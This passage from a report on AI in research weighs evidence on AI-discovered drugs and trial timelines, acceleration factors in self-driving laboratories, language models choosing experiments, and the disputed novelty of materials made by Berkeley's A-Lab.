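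BEN-2293 is a clearer case of a good molecule with the wrong target. BenevolentAI's software proposed the target from a network of published biomedical findings. The company tested the drug, an ointment, for 28 days on 91 adults with eczema. They tolerated it well, but it had no measurable effect on the disease. Within weeks, BenevolentAI announced that it would cut up to 180 jobs.

The results for REC-994 were more ambiguous. The abnormal blood vessels shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. Recursion released its Phase II data in September 2024. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that investors saw a safe drug with little evidence that it worked, and that the share price fell by more than a tenth. Recursion dropped the drug eight months later, along with two others, to narrow its pipeline. The decision may have depended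 on the company's finances as well as the data.

Companies often have mixed motives for dropping a drug. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's clinical failures, attributes the end of EXS-21546 to a competitor's disappointing data, while Exscientia said it would be hard to find a dose that was both safe and effective. Bristol Myers Squibb dropped another Exscientia molecule in October 2025 while cutting costs. Any success rate depends on whether such cases count as failures, and with only ten drugs through Phase II, two or three of these decisions can change the rate substantially.

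Verge Genomics used AI to choose the target of its ALS drug. The company expected the drug to lower a blood protein that signals nerve damage, but the protein's level rose. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks. Its failure and that of BEN-2293 suggest that AI-chosen targets, like any others, can fail because evidence from cells, animals and databases often doesn't hold true in people. Two cases are too few to show whether AI-chosen targets fail less often than others. Rentosertib is the most advanced test of an AI-chosen target, and its Phase III results are about three years away.

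### Whether trials have become shorter

Across the industry, trials have not become shorter. Drugs that finished development in 2025 took a median of 10 years to go from the first human trial to approval, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the median fell for two years after its 2022 peak, then returned to that peak in 2025.

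This is weak evidence about AI, because a drug that finished ten years of trials in 2025 started them in about 2015, before almost any AI-discovered drug did. Figures for individual stages are more up to date. The time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, and the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Part of the increase in trial length came from a change in the mix of trials. Cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before, but their larger share of the total cancelled out the gain.

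Companies already use AI to choose trial sites, find eligible patients and draft documents, but these tools have evidently not reversed the trend. They may still have prevented a larger increase, since trials have also become more complicated.

The clearest report of AI shortening human testing comes from Sanofi. The company told Reuters that it saved at least a year in developing lunsekimig, an asthma treatment, by skipping a dose-selection study. An AI-enabled method of turning early biological findings into clinical decisions made this possible, according to Ya Libnan. Phase II took 3.6 years for drugs approved in 2011–2020, so a one-year saving would shorten it to 2.6 years, a speedup of about 1.4 times, if the whole saving came in that phase.

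Skipping a whole study is a promising way to save time because it removes recruitment, treatment and analysis. But Sanofi's estimate is hard to check because it relies on comparison with a study that never took place, and companies sometimes skip dose studies without AI. If the predicted dose is wrong, the company may find out only in a much larger trial and lose more than the year it saved.

Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, and reached Phase III several months before Insilico did. Its two trials each need 786 people. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, and the company expects to finish enrolment in the first half of 2028. Recruitment will therefore take at least two of the roughly three years until the results, however good the antibody is.

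### Would better drugs make trials shorter?

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that as AI gets better at designing drugs, trials will become much faster and might take one year. Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei has confused the chance that a trial succeeds, which depends on the drug, with the time it takes, which depends mostly on recruitment, regulation and how quickly the disease progresses.

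Teslo's best example is osteoporosis. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, which loses bone much as women do after menopause. Partly as a result, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% for all diseases. But the trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

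The example shows that a high success rate doesn't by itself make trials short. But Amodei's argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the size of a drug's benefit, which does affect how large a trial must be. By a standard formula, a trial of a drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs about 330 fractures to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit, while a trial of a drug that prevents 70% needs about 29. With the more effective drug, a company could enrol a tenth as many people or stop much sooner. The osteoporosis trials often succeed, but they still have to detect a moderate improvement over the treatments patients already receive.

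But even a drug with a large benefit has to be tested for safety. Given zasocitinib's results, fewer than 20 patients in each group would be enough to show that it clears the skin better than placebo. Regulators want far more than that, and Phase III trials usually include 300 to 3,000. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects no more than about 1 in 1,000 people. A more effective drug needs just as many patients for this check, and it still takes two years to find a side effect that appears only after two years.

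Rentosertib's Phase III trial has both kinds of limit. If the drug works as well as it appeared to in Phase IIa, and patients vary as much as they did then, a trial with roughly 40 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting its effect on breathing after 12 weeks. Insilico plans to enrol about four times as many, which allows for a smaller effect and gives more information about safety. A more effective drug could therefore have been tested in a smaller trial, which would have recruited patients faster. But patients with a chronic disease may take the drug for years, so the trial follows each of them for 52 weeks to see whether the benefit lasts, which would take up all of Amodei's year even if recruitment and approval were instant.

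A defender of Amodei can answer that Teslo describes present systems. People decided how to recruit patients for trials, how regulators review trials and how long companies wait between them, and they can change those decisions. The COVID-19 vaccines showed how much time governments and companies can save when they want to. AI much more capable than today's might also run trials more efficiently or find new ways to measure a drug's effect.

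Teslo accepts part of this and proposes reforms of this kind. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator, without the separate regulatory review that the United States requires. People in the industry told Teslo in informal interviews that trials there begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. Regulators could also accept more surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as bone density, that change sooner than the outcomes they predict, such as fractures. A 2015 study of cancer research that Teslo cites found 112% more private investment in blood cancers, where regulators usually accept surrogates, than in solid tumours, where they accept them only about half the time.

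The disagreement is then about whether better AI would bring about such changes. Teslo thinks the hard part is institutional. The effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years because the data were scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for the work, and the regulatory process was slow and unclear. AI could have analysed the data faster, but it couldn't have made the companies share them. Amodei's side could reply that pressure for reform will grow once many highly effective drugs are waiting for trials. That prediction about politics may be true, but it can't be tested with evidence from the drugs of the 2020s.

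AI-discovered drugs have so far failed in Phase II about as often as other drugs. Today's models are trained mostly on data from cells and animals, which are poor guides to what will help people. Teslo argues that the models need much more human data to improve on this record, and that most of it has to come from trials. Small early trials can supply it fairly quickly, especially under rules like Australia's, but the first generations of better models would still have to wait for trials that run at roughly today's speed.

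## Controlled comparisons in self-driving laboratories

Drug companies hardly ever develop the same medicine twice, once with AI and once without. Self-driving laboratories can come much closer to such a comparison because one experiment takes minutes or hours instead of years, and the same robot can run the experiments an algorithm chooses and then those a chemist chooses. These comparisons are therefore among the fairest available, but most of them report the number of experiments rather than the number of days.

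### How the loop works

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, describe one of the simplest examples. Their robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, and has to find the proportions that absorb light in the same way as a target mixture. Each round has five steps:

1. Software fits a model to the results so far, which predicts how much light any mixture would absorb.
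2. A selection rule uses the predictions to pick the next mixture.
3. The robot pipettes the four liquids into a small well and mixes them.
4. An instrument measures the absorbed light at three wavelengths.
5. The software adds the result to its data, and the next round begins.

A round takes about five minutes, and the laboratory ran 48 rounds at a stretch without human help.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this design to Eve, an earlier robot for drug discovery. By King's definition, a robot that works through a chemist's list of experiments is only automated. In a self-driving laboratory, the results determine the next experiment, within limits that people set. These laboratories usually look for the best recipe within a given set of ingredients and settings, though some, such as the Berkeley A-Lab, try to make new compounds instead.

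The most common selection method is Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model to predict the result of every untested recipe and to estimate how far off each prediction could be. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. Its estimated error is therefore small for recipes close to those the laboratory has already tried and larger for the rest.

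The selection rule must balance a safe small gain against a risky large one. A common rule picks the recipe with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best yield so far is 60%. One new recipe is very similar to the best one and will almost certainly yield 61%, so its expected improvement is about 1 point. Another is unlike anything tested and is equally likely to yield 40% or 70%. Its expected improvement is half of 10 points, or 5, so the rule picks it even though its average yield is only 55%. If it yields 40%, the result still improves the model's predictions for similar recipes.

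The model needs data before it can predict anything, so the version that Qin and colleagues used starts with 12 random mixtures and then chooses the other 36 one at a time.

### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed attempts to measure how much these algorithms save. Researchers run two campaigns on the same problem, one with the algorithm and one with a reference method. They can then fix the goal and compare the number of experiments, or fix the number of experiments and compare the results:

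acceleration factor = (experiments the reference method needs to reach a given result) / (experiments the algorithm needs)

enhancement factor = (algorithm's best result after n experiments) / (reference method's best result after n experiments)

Suppose a chemist wants a yield of 80%. Choosing recipes at random takes 90 experiments to reach it, and using the algorithm takes 15, so the acceleration factor is 90/15, or 6. If the best random recipe after 15 experiments gives 64%, the enhancement factor at that point is 80/64, or 1.25.

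The acceleration factor depends heavily on the goal. If recipes are picked at random, the chance that none of n recipes is in the top 1% is 0.99^n, which drops to one half at 69 experiments. For the top 0.1%, it takes 693. An algorithm that needs 15 experiments to reach the top 1% and 30 to reach the top 0.1% would have acceleration factors of 4.6 and 23 on the same problem.

This happened in a study of 3D structures that a robot crushed to measure their toughness. The laboratory tested a grid of 600 evenly spaced designs, three times each. The algorithm's acceleration factor was 18 for matching the best design from the grid and 56 for reaching the algorithm's own best result within a time limit. Both factors seem to count all 1,800 grid tests, so testing each design once would have cut the 18 to about 6. The enhancement factor was only 1.2.

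Even a strong algorithm can have a low enhancement factor. If the best possible recipe is only 1.3 times as good as the median one, no algorithm can have an enhancement factor above about 1.3 against random picking.

### What the published factors measure

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, but only about 40% of them compared performance with anything. Their final set of 42 studies contained 63 comparisons. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

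The speedup factor tended to rise with the number of variables. Testing every combination of two variables at ten levels each takes 100 experiments, while six variables take a million. An algorithm that follows trends in the data can skip most of them. Its advantage over random picking in the quality of results peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrank because random picking eventually finds good recipes too.

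The review distinguishes three sources of data. In a physical comparison, the laboratory runs both campaigns. In a replayed comparison, the algorithm draws on past experiments, and in a simulated one, it queries a computer model. The table gives examples of each.

| Type | What the algorithm improved | Variables | Comparator | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Light emission of quantum dots | 9 | Evenly spread sample | 37.5 |
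| Physical | Toughness of structures | 4 | Grid | 18 or 56 |
| Physical | Optical response of gold nanoparticles | 7 | Random picking | 10 |
| Physical | Stability of films under heat and light | 3 | Grid | 2.5 |
| Replayed | Conductivity and processing temperature of metal films | 4 | Random picking | 100 |
| Replayed | Conductivity of battery electrolytes | 3 | Random picking | 6 |
| Replayed | Solubility of drugs | 6 | Random picking | 5 |
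| Simulated | Light absorption of nanoparticles | 5 | Random picking | 7.4 |
| Simulated | Synthesis temperature | 1 | Human experts | 1.3 |

The review lists 33 acceleration factors individually. The median is 18 for physical comparisons, 5 for replayed ones and 7.4 for simulated ones. Physical comparisons are the most realistic, but there are only seven, and three come from work on the same kind of tough structure.

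One of the largest factors, 37.5 for quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals), is 150 divided by 4. The laboratory first ran 150 evenly spread experiments, and the algorithm beat the best of them in four more. But the algorithm had learned from those 150 results, so it needed 154 experiments in total. Another of the largest, a factor of 100, comes from a simulated campaign with a model built on real data. The algorithm took 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples, but few laboratories would make 10,000 films at random.

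Of the 33 factors, 25 compare an algorithm with random picking, a grid or another evenly spread sample. Six compare two algorithms, and only two involve people. Chemists don't usually pick recipes at random, so a median of 6 is weak evidence of how much faster an algorithm is than the people it would replace. Teams also have more reason to publish a comparison when their algorithm wins.

### Against human experimenters

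One of the two speed-up factors involving people compares them with random picking rather than an algorithm. The other comes from a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature. Experts needed 13 or 14 trials, while Bayesian optimisation with suitable settings needed ten, making it 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. People should do best on problems with one variable, like this one, because they can plot the results as a curve and see where the peak lies.

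Shields and colleagues ran a larger test, which Adesiji and colleagues also describe. Fifty expert chemists and 50 runs of an optimiser each searched a ten-variable space for the best conditions for a reaction, using yields that a laboratory had already measured. In the first five experiments the chemists' yields were 15% higher, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. It consistently reached yields above 99%, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

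The chemists' early lead probably came from knowing which solvents and catalysts tend to work, which an optimiser without that knowledge has to spend its first experiments finding out. The optimiser therefore offers nothing to a chemist who would be satisfied with the yield after five experiments, but it could save a great deal for one who wants the last few per cent.

*Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI at choosing experiments for a physical robot at the University of Liverpool. The aim was to mix a catalyst that uses light to release hydrogen from water, choosing from 25 ingredients. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chose the first 23 batches. The experiment then split into three branches, each with ten more batches of 16 mixtures. Four chemists chose the batches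 in one branch, and the model chose them in the other two.

The chemists found the most active catalyst, which released an average of 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour over 15 repeat measurements, compared with 117 and 103 for the best catalysts from the model's two runs. The 23-micromole gap is much too large to be measurement noise, but the 9-micromole gap could be. One human team and two model runs are also too few to show how often chemists would win.

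The chemists tried more varied mixtures, 88 different ones compared with 75 and 64. The model also made mistakes that a laboratory notebook would have prevented. It once repeated an entire batch, and it went back to an amount of platinum that had been best under earlier conditions. The researchers attribute these mistakes to failures of its data-analysis tool and the limited amount of text it could process at once. Both could improve quickly, so the result is a poor guide to how later models will compare with chemists.

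### Language models that choose experiments

Most self-driving laboratories already have Bayesian optimisation, so a language model is useful there only if it chooses experiments better or takes over other work. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) found that classical methods consistently outperformed open-source language models, which learned little from experimental results. Shuffling the results before showing them to the models did not change their performance, so they were evidently relying on prior knowledge.

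Prior knowledge can still help at the start of a campaign, as it did for the 50 chemists. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that a language model combined with Bayesian optimisation beat Bayesian optimisation alone, particularly when the language model's hypotheses guided the first experiments. A language model by itself did best when it chose one experiment at a time.

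A newer model did much better on the dye-mixing robot. Qin and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and Bayesian optimisation on the same three targets, with up to 48 experiments for each. They didn't tell the model that the task involved colour, so it couldn't use what it knew about dyes, but it could write and run code to analyse the results.

| Target | Bayesian optimisation | Claude Opus 5 | Acceleration factor |
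|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 experiments | 10 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 34 experiments | 23 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Not reached in 48 | 11 | At least 4.4 |

Part of the gap arose because Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures. On two of the three targets, Claude finished before Bayesian optimisation had used any results to choose a mixture. Claude first tested equal parts of all the liquids, then each liquid alone, and fitted curves to the results. That plan is sensible for any smooth problem with few variables, and a person could have programmed it. Each method had only one attempt at each target, so luck may have affected the results.

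A language model can also manage a campaign while leaving most of the choices to Bayesian optimisation. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent control of a robot that runs light-driven reactions in continuous flow. The agent defined the search, started it, checked suspicious measurements and changed the goal when its operator asked. It stopped after 23 experiments with a yield of 58.8%. In an earlier campaign on the same robot and reaction, people directed the Bayesian optimisation, used 50 experiments and reached 70.9%.

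The agent used less than half as many experiments but got a worse result. An acceleration factor can't be calculated for the 70.9% yield because the agent never reached it. When the human-directed campaign had spent the same amount on consumables as the agent's, its yield was already higher, at 63.9%. The agent's conditions wasted less material, and its campaign cost 13% less overall, including $110 for running the language model. Its main advantage may be that a chemist with no training in optimisation could have started it by describing the goal in ordinary language.

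OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, ran a much larger experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, in which the contents of broken-open bacteria make a protein. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. R&D World puts the number of experiments at 36,000. The ingredients for a gram of a standard test protein ended up costing $422, 40% less than the $698 for the best published mixture. About half the saving came from cheaper ingredients and half from a 27% higher output of protein per litre.

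The $698 figure allows a comparison of cost, but not of speed. Neither a team of chemists nor a standard optimiser used the same robots for the same six months, so nobody knows how many experiments either would have needed.

After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA template and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis software and the paper that described the $698 mixture. Costs fell and output rose sharply in the fourth round, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The figures for the $698 mixture come from its inventors. Making that mixture with Ginkgo's improved extract would have shown how much of the 40% came from GPT-5's designs.

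### From fewer experiments to less time

An acceleration factor equals the speedup in time only if the laboratory runs its experiments one after another and they all take equally long. Suppose a machine can test a plate of 96 recipes in a day. A grid search needs no feedback between experiments, so it can test all 96 in one day. An algorithm that picks one recipe a day and needs only 16 has an acceleration factor of 6, but it takes 16 days.

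Laboratories choose recipes in batches as a compromise between speed and accuracy. Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, had a robot mix 128 dye samples in batches of 1 to 64. Smaller batches generally came closer to the target colour but took longer. Mixing the samples one at a time took 8 hours and 12 minutes. The robot spent 37% of that time moving samples between machines, and better choices of dye would not make those movements faster.

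Reported savings in calendar time usually have several sources. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a project that found a record-setting catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into propylene in 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 weeks for conventional work. The laboratory could test 30 catalysts in two hours, and chemists improved the algorithm's model by hand, so the estimated twelvefold speedup reflects the combined effect of equipment, software and human expertise.

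An earlier Liverpool robot became famous for an even larger estimate, that it worked 1,000 times faster than human researchers. In 2020 it carried out 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst six times as active as the one it started with. Times Higher Education's *Robot scientist ‘works 1,000 times faster’ than human researchers* also reports that the robot optimised the reaction in two to three days, while a person would need several months. If "several" means three to six, the robot was 30 to 90 times as fast, but nobody measured a person doing the same work. Much of the gain came from longer working hours, since the robot ran for 172 of the 192 hours, according to Lab Online's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*.

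The 2026 experiment in Liverpool shows that a large cut in reasoning time can shorten the experiments much less. The four chemists logged 34.7 person-hours of reasoning over 19 days. Möller and colleagues report that the language model needed about one hour, but that experiments went only twice as fast. The robot still had to weigh, mix, illuminate and measure every sample. Part of the speedup probably came from the model being always available, because the chemists' log has no entries from 31 March to 5 April.

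Faster decisions would have helped the flow-chemistry campaign even less. It lasted 128 hours, with the robot busy for 34 and idle for 94. Most of the idle time came from nights and a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. The agent's computing took 2 hours and 16 minutes. Eliminating it would have shortened the campaign by less than 2%, far less than having staff reload the robot at night.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories remove it. Yet the six rounds of experiments at Ginkgo took an average of a month each, although a single reaction needed only about 20 hours. The rounds took longer partly because they involved up to 146 plates each. Staff also had to buy new ingredients, prepare extract and reformulate solutions that formed solids or that the machines couldn't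 dispense accurately.

Preparation and faults take time in smaller laboratories too. Some of the Liverpool catalysts had to be stirred for 72 hours before the robot could use them, and staff replaced the stock solutions at least every four days. Partway through, the chemists noticed that the best mixtures were producing more hydrogen than the detector could measure. They cut the time under the lamp from 60 minutes to 15, and the language model then had to retest the mixtures it had previously selected as best. The model could not have detected the fault because it received only the final numbers, not the distorted signal.

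Faults can also mislead an algorithm. In another experiment by Möller and colleagues, a robot searched for a liquid that forms droplets of a particular shape. A lamp had shifted slightly, so two measurements failed, and the software recorded them as extremely bad results. This steered the search away from some of the most promising recipes until the agent identified the cause and restarted with corrected data.

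None of these figures includes the time needed to build the laboratory. Suppose a team spends 26 weeks building a robot, and an algorithm then cuts the experiments from 24 weeks to 4, an acceleration factor of 6. If the team needed the robot anyway, the whole project takes 30 weeks instead of 50, a speedup of 1.7. If chemists could have done the experiments by hand in 24 weeks, building the robot made the project 6 weeks longer. A second project on the same robot would get the full sixfold speedup, so self-driving laboratories save the most time when they are reused for many similar problems.

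People set the goal in all these experiments, and usually the list of ingredients as well. At Ginkgo, however, GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients, several of which ended up in the best mixtures. In the droplet experiment, the target was an angle of 65 degrees between the droplet and the surface beneath it, and the best result was 67.8 degrees. The agent concluded that the two available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target and recommended replacing them. That advice may have prevented weeks of useless optimisation, but finding better ingredients requires a new search, which isn't included in the acceleration factor for the original search.

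## The Berkeley A-Lab and the dispute over its new materials

The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tries to make crystals that researchers have so far only computed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 29 November 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists soon argued that none of the 41 was new. In January 2026 *Nature*, which had published the paper, corrected the count to 36 compounds out of 57 targets and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

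### How the A-Lab worked

The team, led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder, took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, and checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. It kept crystals that were predicted to be stable or very nearly stable and were not in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known crystals. It also dropped any composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic substances or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of them would survive in air, and the team chose from these based on which ingredients it could easily get.

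For each target, software proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones, much as a chemist would. Szymanski and colleagues' supplementary information gives the example of a magnesium nickel phosphate. The first recipe used the most common ingredients for magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. For the second, the software searched 28,598 known materials for a similar one, found a barium magnesium phosphate, copied its ingredients and replaced the barium compound with nickel oxide. A separate model predicted a temperature for each recipe. The laboratory used the average, 900 °C, so that all the recipes could share a furnace.

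One robot arm weighed the powders and mixed them with ethanol into a slurry. A second loaded the dried samples into one of four furnaces, up to eight at a time. The furnace heated them slowly, held the chosen temperature for four hours and cooled down. A third arm took each sample to be ground and put it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. Software used the scan to estimate what the powder contained. If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab moved on to the next target. Otherwise it tried new recipes.

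The A-Lab's attempts to make a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe2P2O9, show how its software chose new recipes. The first four recipes, at 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C the same ingredients turned into two simpler phosphates. Combining those two would release only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom, so they had little tendency to react further. The software proposed new combinations of ingredients, and one of them formed a different intermediate, which would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom in reacting to form the target. At 1,000 °C this route gave a powder that was 75% target.

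Recipes based on published chemistry produced 35 of the 41 compounds, and this method of learning from failures produced the other six. The A-Lab tested 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and 37% of them produced their target.

Slow reactions explained 11 of the 17 failures. Chemists usually deal with a slow reaction by regrinding the powder and heating it again, or by raising the temperature, but the A-Lab's software could do neither. When the researchers tried these remedies by hand, they made two more compounds, for a total of 43.

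### Identifying a powder from its X-ray pattern

A crystal contains regularly spaced layers of atoms, and each layer reflects a small part of an X-ray beam. The reflections reinforce one another only at angles where the beam travels a whole number of extra wavelengths between one layer and the next:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here n is a whole number, λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between repeating layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so a single scan shows a peak for each spacing. The peaks' positions depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit. Their heights depend on the types of atoms and their locations in the unit, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

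Chemists usually identify a powder by proposing a crystal structure, calculating the diffraction pattern it should produce, and adjusting details such as the spacing until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This procedure is called Rietveld refinement. If the powder is a mixture, the calculation has to include every type of crystal in it.

The A-Lab automated both steps. A neural network predicted which crystals were present, and a second program carried out the refinement. Its developers had trained the second program by trial and error to reduce the mismatch in as few steps as possible. They trained it on only eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The 58 targets contained 33 elements, so most of the A-Lab's powders were very different from the training samples. The researchers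 analysed some patterns by hand when the automatic fit was poor.

Even a close match doesn't prove that the proposed structure is right, because different structures can produce nearly the same pattern. Compositional disorder often causes this problem. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a single crystal in which the atoms sit on a regular grid but sodium and potassium share the same positions at random.

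Standard calculations of a crystal's energy need a definite atom at every position, so the Materials Project contains only ordered crystals. A computed crystal may therefore look new because its exact arrangement is missing from the ICSD, even though chemists made the disordered version decades ago. A laboratory that mixes and heats the right ingredients may produce the known disordered compound. If the elements that swap places have similar numbers of electrons, as tin and antimony do, the two versions have almost identical X-ray patterns.

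### The critique of March 2024

Soon after the article appeared, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised its analysis on the social network X. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work with him on a full review. The result, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, covers all 43 compounds, including the two that the researchers had finished by hand. The A-Lab's own analysis classed 36 of the 43 as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. (These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the corrected article.)

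Leeman and colleagues found four types of error among the 36 successes. Many compounds had more than one, and only CaFe2P2O9 had none.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern matched the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The structure used in the refinement was different from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
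| The ICSD already listed the compound | 3 |

Both the second and the third error occur with the magnesium nickel oxide Mg3NiO4, one of the two compounds finished by hand. In the predicted crystal, layers with equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. The arrangement repeats every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the formula gives an angle of 10.6 degrees. Instruments plot twice the angle, so the predicted crystal should produce a peak at 21.1 degrees.

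If nickel and magnesium mix at random, every layer is on average a quarter nickel, so all the layers are equivalent. The spacing then falls to 2.10 ångströms, and the first peak from these layers moves to 43 degrees. The measured pattern has no peak at 21.1 degrees, so the predicted order is missing.

The spacing also fits a random mixture. Pure magnesium oxide repeats every 4.214 ångströms and pure nickel oxide every 4.172, and mixtures of the two fall roughly on a straight line between them. The sample's 4.203 ångströms is 26% of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, close to the 25% expected if a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel, as in Mg3NiO4. The powders had therefore reacted in the right proportions but formed a mixed oxide that chemists have studied for years as a catalyst. The refinement had matched the pattern because it used a disordered structure instead of the predicted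 one.

For other compounds, X-rays can't show whether the A-Lab made something new. The lab reported an ordered oxide of tin, antimony and lead, but the known disordered version would produce almost the same X-ray pattern. Leeman and colleagues matched the measured pattern with the known compound and some tin oxide, and they argue that a known explanation should be preferred when it fits as well as a new one.

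The third error affects 24 of the 36 compounds, so Leeman and colleagues conclude that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered materials. They accept that the A-Lab made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted. Other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so by this count the A-Lab discovered no new materials. The prediction database used a 2021 copy of the ICSD, and Leeman and colleagues agree that predicting compounds others later made was a success for the computations.

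The critique also has limits. The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published images, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. They matched some compounds only roughly to known ones, without a full refinement. They also accept that a different recipe might still produce some of the ordered crystals.

Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automatic refinement was "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the dispute, called the approach very interesting and worthy of a leading journal. But she agreed that the software had wrongly classified variants of the same compound as new ones because it did not account for elements substituting for one another.

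### Ceder's replies and the correction

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023, after Palgrave's first criticisms but before the full critique, with more data supporting the A-Lab's results. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the data included evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. Such evidence helps answer doubts about whether an element entered the crystal at all, but it can't show that the atoms are ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

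Ceder also conceded that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that "it was our objective to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". This is a reasonable defence of imperfect fits, but an autonomous laboratory still has to identify what it has made, because the result determines whether it stops or tries another recipe.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that their claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation". They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and independent reviewers had assessed the results.

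The correction removes a zinc chromium iron oxide, Zn2Cr3FeO8, which the platform's training data had included by mistake. That leaves 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. The manual analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 and was inconclusive for the other four, because known compounds could also explain their patterns.

| | Original article, November 2023 | Corrected article, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
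| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | – | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |

The explanation about novelty is only partly convincing. The original article did describe the targets as new to the laboratory, meaning that they were not in its training data. But the same sentence added that 52 of the 58 "have no previous synthesis reports, to the best of our knowledge", which is a claim about the scientific literature as a whole. The corrected article drops that claim and says that many of the targets, or compounds closely related to them, had been reported before. In the copy on PubMed Central, a public archive of research papers, a summary line below the abstract still credits the A-Lab with discovering 41 novel compounds.

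### What each side can still maintain

Ceder's team can still claim that the A-Lab planned and ran hundreds of experiments with little help, and that it found working recipes for compounds missing from its training data. That is a useful test of automated planning whether or not the compounds are new. But the test was easier than it first seemed, because a target is probably not very hard to make if chemists made a disordered version of it decades ago.

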